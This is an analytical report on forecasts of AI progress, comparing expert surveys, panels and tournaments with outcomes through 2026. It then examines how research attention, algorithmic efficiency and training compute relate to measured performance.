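*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, which contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. A second survey in 2022 covered the same conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from 2023, which added three more conferences and a journal and offered participants $50. It received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those it reached.

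The 2016 survey covered 32 specific tasks, and the 2023 survey covered 39. In 2023, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year. Each respondent answered for only four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates.

Every respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which fills in the years between them, and then average everyone's curves. Take three invented respondents:

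| Chance that the task is feasible | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Respondent C | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Average | 24% | 46% | 71% |

B, the middle respondent, gives a 50% chance at 20 years, but the average probability reaches 50% a few years later because C is so doubtful. Surveys can therefore report different dates for the same set of views, depending on whether they use the median person's date or average the curves.

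The form of the question matters much more. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both are ways of asking for the same probabilities over time, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the second group put the same chance on 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers give them equal weight.

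### Every task but not every job

Forecasts differ even more between two questions that seem almost the same. One asks when unaided machines will "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asks when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. In 2023, the average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

If a job consists of tasks, a machine that is better than people at every task should also be better at every job. But in the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to beat people at every task in 74 years and to be able to replace AI researchers only in about 124 years.

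Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about tasks and the question about all occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

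The gap may also arise because people imagine tasks as short, well-defined pieces of work. A surgeon also has to notice problems nobody has pointed out and decide which to deal with first, so a machine could do every task on a list and still be unable to do the job. The gap should disappear if "do this surgeon's job for a year" itself counts as a task. Readers who see only the 2047 date won't know that "task" can be understood in both ways.

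### How the dates moved

| Date from the average curve | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance for every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance for every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance for every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The year by which surveyed experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The larger and broader sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the other respondents.

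Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in the second and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved only one year earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their views on AI in general more than their views on particular tasks.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of the 2016 respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence again in 2019. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

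### Milestones in December 2026

Some of the forecasts can now be compared with events, at least roughly:

| Task | Even-odds date | Survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2016 | Met early; chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | 2016 | Robots can fold laundry, but probably not at that speed in 2022 |
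| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2016 | Very probably met |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | By 2028 | 2023 | Very probably met |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | About 2050 | 2023 | Met or close, depending on the wording |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | About 2040 | 2023 | Not met |

An even-odds date allows a 50% chance that the event comes earlier, so an early arrival does not by itself make the forecast wrong. But the researchers were also poor at judging which tasks were hard. In 2016, they placed laundry among the easiest of the 32 tasks and the Putnam contest among the hardest.

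The wording matters a lot in the item on unsolved problems. A machine is given a list of famous problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize), and has to "solve one without more input from humans". Experts in the 2023 survey gave even odds of a machine doing this within 27 years, longer than for any other task.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

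Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI alone in its headline, and someone judging by that headline would count the forecast as fulfilled. Under the forecast's strict wording, the proof doesn't settle whether it was. OpenAI's solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came out in September and might settle the question, depending on how much people guided the work.

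Either way, AI contributed to such a result much sooner than researchers expected. The survey also asked what a leading lab could do within a year, even if no lab had done it yet, and a fully automatic solution now looks feasible in that time.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a looser question. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. They put it at 20% by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Riemann proof, which came about 14 months after the survey, clearly meets this condition.

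LEAP surveys its members every month and sometimes repeats a question. It also includes superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

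AGI here means a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. This definition excludes physical work, so the date is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts dates.

In the same survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast.

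### Scores from an earlier tournament

Most LEAP questions concern 2030 or later, so better evidence on accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament that the institute also ran. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI outcomes, participants had given these average probabilities to what actually happened:

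| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Any one of these misses could be bad luck. If the four outcomes were independent and the experts' probabilities were correct, all four would happen together about one time in 500. But one unexpectedly strong generation of models would raise all the scores, so the outcomes are not independent, and the evidence of a general bias is weaker than that figure suggests. Even so, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters.

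Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had some advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

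### Two revisions in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. She noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

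The time horizon reported since then, roughly 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. Although that figure comes from METR's newer tasks, her upward revision in March seems so far to have been too large.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", has also changed its forecasts several times. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

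The AI Futures Project made a much larger change to its forecasts on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors agreed that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

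Their forecast relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. LEAP's experts, by contrast, gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Different definitions explain some of this gap, and LEAP's experts answered six months earlier, but the two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### Objections to expert surveys

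The sample in Müller and Bostrom's survey may be unusual. Walsh (2017) objects in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who choose that subject may well expect it to succeed sooner than others do.

AI Impacts reduced this problem by contacting all authors at major venues and describing the survey vaguely in its invitations. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. However, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so the survey underrepresents the people most likely to have seen unreleased models.

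Walsh's broader survey is somewhat reassuring because it gave similar dates. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. But forecasts still varied with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asia expected this only 11 years sooner than the others.

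**Answers depend on the wording.** A change of format can double the expected wait, so the exact date deserves little trust. Comparisons over time are more reliable, provided the questions stay the same. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined figure from 2022 (37 years), so the format doesn't explain the shift towards earlier dates.

**Vague milestones are hard to judge.** It is unclear how to tell whether a novel is "good enough" for the *New York Times* bestseller list, since sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. LEAP avoids some disputes by letting a majority of its panel decide whether AGI exists, but forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as technological progress.

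Questions that ask forecasters to predict the panel's answers can confuse readers too. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to call progress "rapid" in 2030 may be almost certain that most of the panel will choose something else, so the 30% is not the chance of rapid progress. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute misreported such a question and corrected its report after readers complained.

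**Experts have a weak record.** Knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing how to forecast, and the tournament results support this objection. One reply is that groups do better than individuals. Another is that knowledge of the field seems to have helped on the four AI questions. The domain experts were too cautious, but they gave those outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

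AI may also become a serious competitor to human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, models now probably do about as well as superforecasters on this test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining human forecasters with AI, though the organisation has an interest in the answer.

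Moving every forecast earlier to correct for past underestimates is risky. Cotra's second forecast shows one danger, and the laundry forecast shows another, because moving it earlier would have made it worse.

### What wrong forecasts can still measure

A survey can measure changes in opinion whether or not the opinions are right. LEAP does this best when it surveys the same people again, because a change in who took part can't then explain a change in the average. In 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

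Surveys also measure how much experts disagree. Bazir reports that differences between experts account for 51% of the variance in LEAP's forecasts. A median does not show this disagreement, because a median date of 2050 could come from a group that mostly agrees or from one split between 2030 and 2100.

Comparing forecasts with results shows how much an advance surprised informed people, even across fields that share no benchmark. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the domain experts' median forecast was $3.50. A general tendency to underestimate new technology therefore can't explain their forecasts about AI.

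## How research attention, methods and computing power relate to performance

Paper counts exist for far more subjects than comparable test scores do, so some researchers use published attention as a substitute for measured progress. The most developed attempt is *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), a study of which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. The researchers broke 119 occupations down into 59 tasks, such as lifting people or reading memos. AI benchmarks don't resemble these tasks, so they connected the two through 14 cognitive abilities, including visual processing, planning and communication. Six annotators marked the abilities that each work task requires, and AI specialists did the same for 328 benchmarks.

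Each benchmark's weight is its research intensity, meaning its share of the yearly documents in AI Topics, the archive of news and research behind the facet curves. An occupation's exposure to AI is then

E = Σ wⱼ · aⱼ

where wⱼ is the relative importance of ability j in the occupation, aⱼ is that ability's share of research attention, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Suppose visual processing gets 20% of the attention and sensorimotor interaction (handling things) gets 5%. Someone who screens offensive pictures online and needs only visual processing has an exposure of 0.20. A surgeon who needs both abilities equally has an exposure of 0.125.

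Tolan and colleagues measured research attention because they saw no sound way to compare scores across benchmarks. A five-point gain in object-recognition accuracy has no obvious equivalent in Go or translation, and it is often unclear whether a gain came from better methods, more data or faster hardware. Their measure of attention, a share of documents, at least has the same unit for every benchmark.

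### From attention to progress

Research attention indicates progress only if the documents reflect research effort, that effort produces better results, and better results mean that machines have more of the ability in question.

The link between documents and effort is uncertain. Tolan and colleagues compared their figures with Google searches for the same benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 when they excluded benchmarks with very few searches, but this only compares one kind of attention with another. Some of the figures also look odd. The game of Go averaged about 17% of the hits from 2009 to 2018, compared with 3% for ImageNet. Its share did not rise over the decade, even though AlphaGo beat a world-class player in 2016. Some of these documents may contain the verb "go" rather than refer to the game.

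The paper is somewhat inconsistent about whether research effort leads to results. It warns that research intensity does not indicate progress, since researchers may be heading into a dead end, but it also assumes that high intensity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress with practical uses in the short term. Something like this assumption is needed to draw conclusions about jobs from the exposure scores. An earlier version, *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), described the same 328 benchmarks as a way to evaluate progress, so the 2021 wording is more careful.

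Because the data end in 2018, we can compare them with later progress. Language comprehension and logical reasoning were among the abilities that got the most attention, and language models have since improved greatly at both. But their shares of attention had been falling slightly, while that of visual processing was rising. The level of attention therefore predicted later progress fairly well, but the trend predicted it poorly. General methods can also improve abilities that few researchers are working on. Social interaction got almost no attention, yet the ADeLe profiles show that models trained to reason at length also got better at questions about other people's minds.

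Benchmarks are also only loosely linked to abilities because researchers often reuse datasets for other tasks, as Koch and colleagues found. A count of papers that mention ImageNet, for example, includes work on both recognising and producing pictures.

### When attention falls because a task is solved

Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers pay less attention to problems that are already solved and to those that are still too hard. Chess is the familiar example of a solved problem. The following invented figures show what this does to the relationship between papers and scores:

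| Year | Papers on the task | Best score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 40 | 40% | 10 points |
| 3 | 80 | 70% | 30 points |
| 4 | 40 | 90% | 20 points |
| 5 | 10 | 95% | 5 points |

The number of papers correlates weakly with scores (0.10) but strongly with gains in scores (0.93). Research attention may therefore be a reasonable sign of how fast scores are changing but useless as a sign of how good machines are. The strong correlation doesn't show which came first, since a sudden gain may have attracted the papers.

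The task has ten papers in both year 1 and year 5, so an exposure measure based on attention would give it the same weight in both years. But machines fail at it in year 1 and nearly always succeed in year 5, when employers could use them. Without a performance score, no one can tell whether a fall in the number of papers means researchers solved the problem or gave up on it.

### Starting from scores

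Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) took the opposite approach to the same question about jobs. According to Tolan and colleagues, Felten's team fitted a straight line to the results EFF had collected for each benchmark, then linked the rates of progress to abilities that people use at work. This measures performance directly, but it assumes that slopes on different tests are comparable. If one test score rose from 40% to 60% in four years and another rose from 95% to 99%, the first line would be five times as steep, even though errors fell by only a third on the first test and by 80% on the second.

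Tolan and colleagues object that straight lines fit sudden breakthroughs poorly, and that EFF's collection covered fewer kinds of AI than theirs. It is also hard to update a measure based on a notebook that nobody has maintained since 2017.

Tolan and colleagues compared their ranking of occupations with three others, which were based on EFF's scores, patents and a rubric for judging which tasks suit machine learning. Their ranking agreed most with the EFF-based one, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, but all three rank correlations were below 0.5. Research attention and measured progress thus lead to rather different conclusions about jobs, although the studies also used different data on what workers do.

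The case for using research attention as a substitute for performance is weaker now than it was in 2021, because capability indices put scores from different tests on one scale, at least for language models. Some newer research on occupations uses neither attention nor these indices. *Working with AI* (2025), for example, starts from what people use AI for and how often their conversations with it succeed.

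### Who sets the records

Researchers can also compare attention and performance by group. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code. They connected each result to its paper and grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on co-authorship and other links. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the state of the art.

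This suggests that sustained effort helps groups set records, but part of the effect may come simply from making more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of setting a record, a group that tries ten times has about a 40% chance of setting at least one. Groups that include companies probably also have more computing power. Because all 25 benchmarks were popular, the study can't show whether the same effort would have led to records on neglected ones.

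To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what resources each result took. In *Tracking AI* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez proposed a database, the AIcollaboratory, that would record each system's result on each test and how the testers obtained it. The proposal does not compare attention with results, but it lists the lack of transparency about resources as one reason it is hard to tell what AI systems can do.

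### Better methods or more computing power

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is usually called its training compute. Algorithmic progress means that less compute is needed to reach a given performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift of the whole curve that relates compute to capability. For example, if a developer needs 8 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score, and a year later a better training recipe needs only 4 × 10²⁴, the gain is twofold. A developer who still uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations then gets a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 16 × 10²⁴.

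Outsiders can rarely observe such gains directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that measured inputs do not explain. In the simplest version,

C = A · T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If C grows twelvefold and T fourfold, A must have grown threefold. But if T really only doubled, A grew sixfold. Any error in the estimated growth of compute goes straight into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

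Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, found in 2013 that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware to progress in areas including chess, Go and physics simulations. She considered this estimate optimistic because people notice the problems on which progress is fast. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) extended part of her analysis and also covered image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

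The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of models. They found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halving every eight months.

### A few innovations account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where those 22,000-fold gains came from. They replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time with older or simpler versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and the way the network represents word order. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate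 gains, including the switch from older LSTM networks to transformers, gave 21.7-fold. All the changes together gave only 7.9-fold, because some overlap.

Other changes matter more as training runs grow. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023:

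| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The second row covers the move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that training data should grow as fast as model size.

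The reconstruction still falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap. Extrapolation errors are possible because none of the transformers in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, while the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²² operations. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning transformers than LSTMs at large scale, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the trend implies. The exact multiple of 352 is therefore unreliable, but the finding that one change outweighed all the others is more secure because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the experiments.

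If an algorithm's efficiency gains grow with scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word. The technique might make training about 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopted it early would see its efficiency gain over the old method grow just by training larger models.

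Estimates of efficiency growth therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant, at twofold, relative to ordinary transformers. Davidson thinks companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, so this effect would hardly inflate their own figures. It is a bigger problem for historical estimates that go back to 2012.

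### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to make a more recent estimate. They assume that

C = k · log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they looked at families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

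This figure depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only three model families with four models each. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain. When extra compute seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to anywhere from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Ho and colleagues also assume that k never changes, which is doubtful if the best innovations help large training runs more than small ones.

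The estimate also depends on which models define the frontier. The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models, while using the models with the best recipes gives about ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the estimate is driven by a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with 100 units of compute when the best recipe would have needed 20, and a year later the best recipe needs 5. Matching the first developer now takes one-twentieth of the compute it used, but the best recipe has improved only fourfold. Both figures are correct, but the fourfold improvement is the better measure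 of algorithmic progress.

Studies also disagree on whether to count gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so they may have missed gains from recipes that only help at large scale.

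| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small language models, including better data | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Language models, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Language models, from published results | 2.8-fold |
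| Ho and colleagues | To 2025 | Leading models' benchmark scores | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up, including training after the first stage | 16- to 60-fold |

The low estimates mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. The two highest rely on benchmark scores, which also reflect later training. Some of the difference may come from a real acceleration since 2023, but the definitions have changed too much to tell what share.

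### Evidence from inside the companies

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

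If so, outside studies have probably underestimated how efficient these models are. But they have underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress only if the overestimate has grown over time. McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Drawing on published data, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI scores, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A measure based on pretraining alone would miss this improvement. However, the improvement can't all be credited to algorithms, because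 reinforcement learning also uses compute.

Developers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With these exponents, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that progress depends on compute as well as labour, since researchers can't find out which ideas work without testing them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also treats algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So even if algorithms account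 for most of the recent gains, progress might have been much slower with much less compute.

### Whether papers predict a method's contribution

The transformer is the best example of research attention and contribution going together. It is among the most studied methods in AI and accounts for most of the efficiency gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. But the growth in papers came largely after the gains in performance. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, but in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, use of the keyword "language model" rose sharply only after 2022. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in 2024, and the number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" more than quadrupled the next year. Publication delays explain part of the lag, but someone who relied on paper counts would still have noticed both changes late.

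Attention to a task is a somewhat better sign of progress than attention to a method. Tolan and colleagues point to translation and object recognition, where intense research accompanied undeniable progress. The transformer came out of work on translation, but no one in 2016 could have used the counts to predict which of the many methods under study would matter.

The number of papers on a topic is also a poor guide to how much the research improves performance. Researchers have proposed many optimizers and other refinements to neural networks, but most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than half. The Chinchilla paper, a single study of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, may have improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at large scale. Better data brought the largest gains in Patel and Han's experiments, but a search for named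 methods would miss most of this work because much of it consists of collecting and filtering text. The search would also miss companies' unpublished work.

Paper counts are good evidence of which methods researchers use, but they only weakly indicate how much each method contributes to performance. Removing or replacing a method and retraining the model is a much better test, provided researchers do it at several scales. On small models, the transformer's improvement over the LSTM would have looked useful but far smaller than 352-fold.
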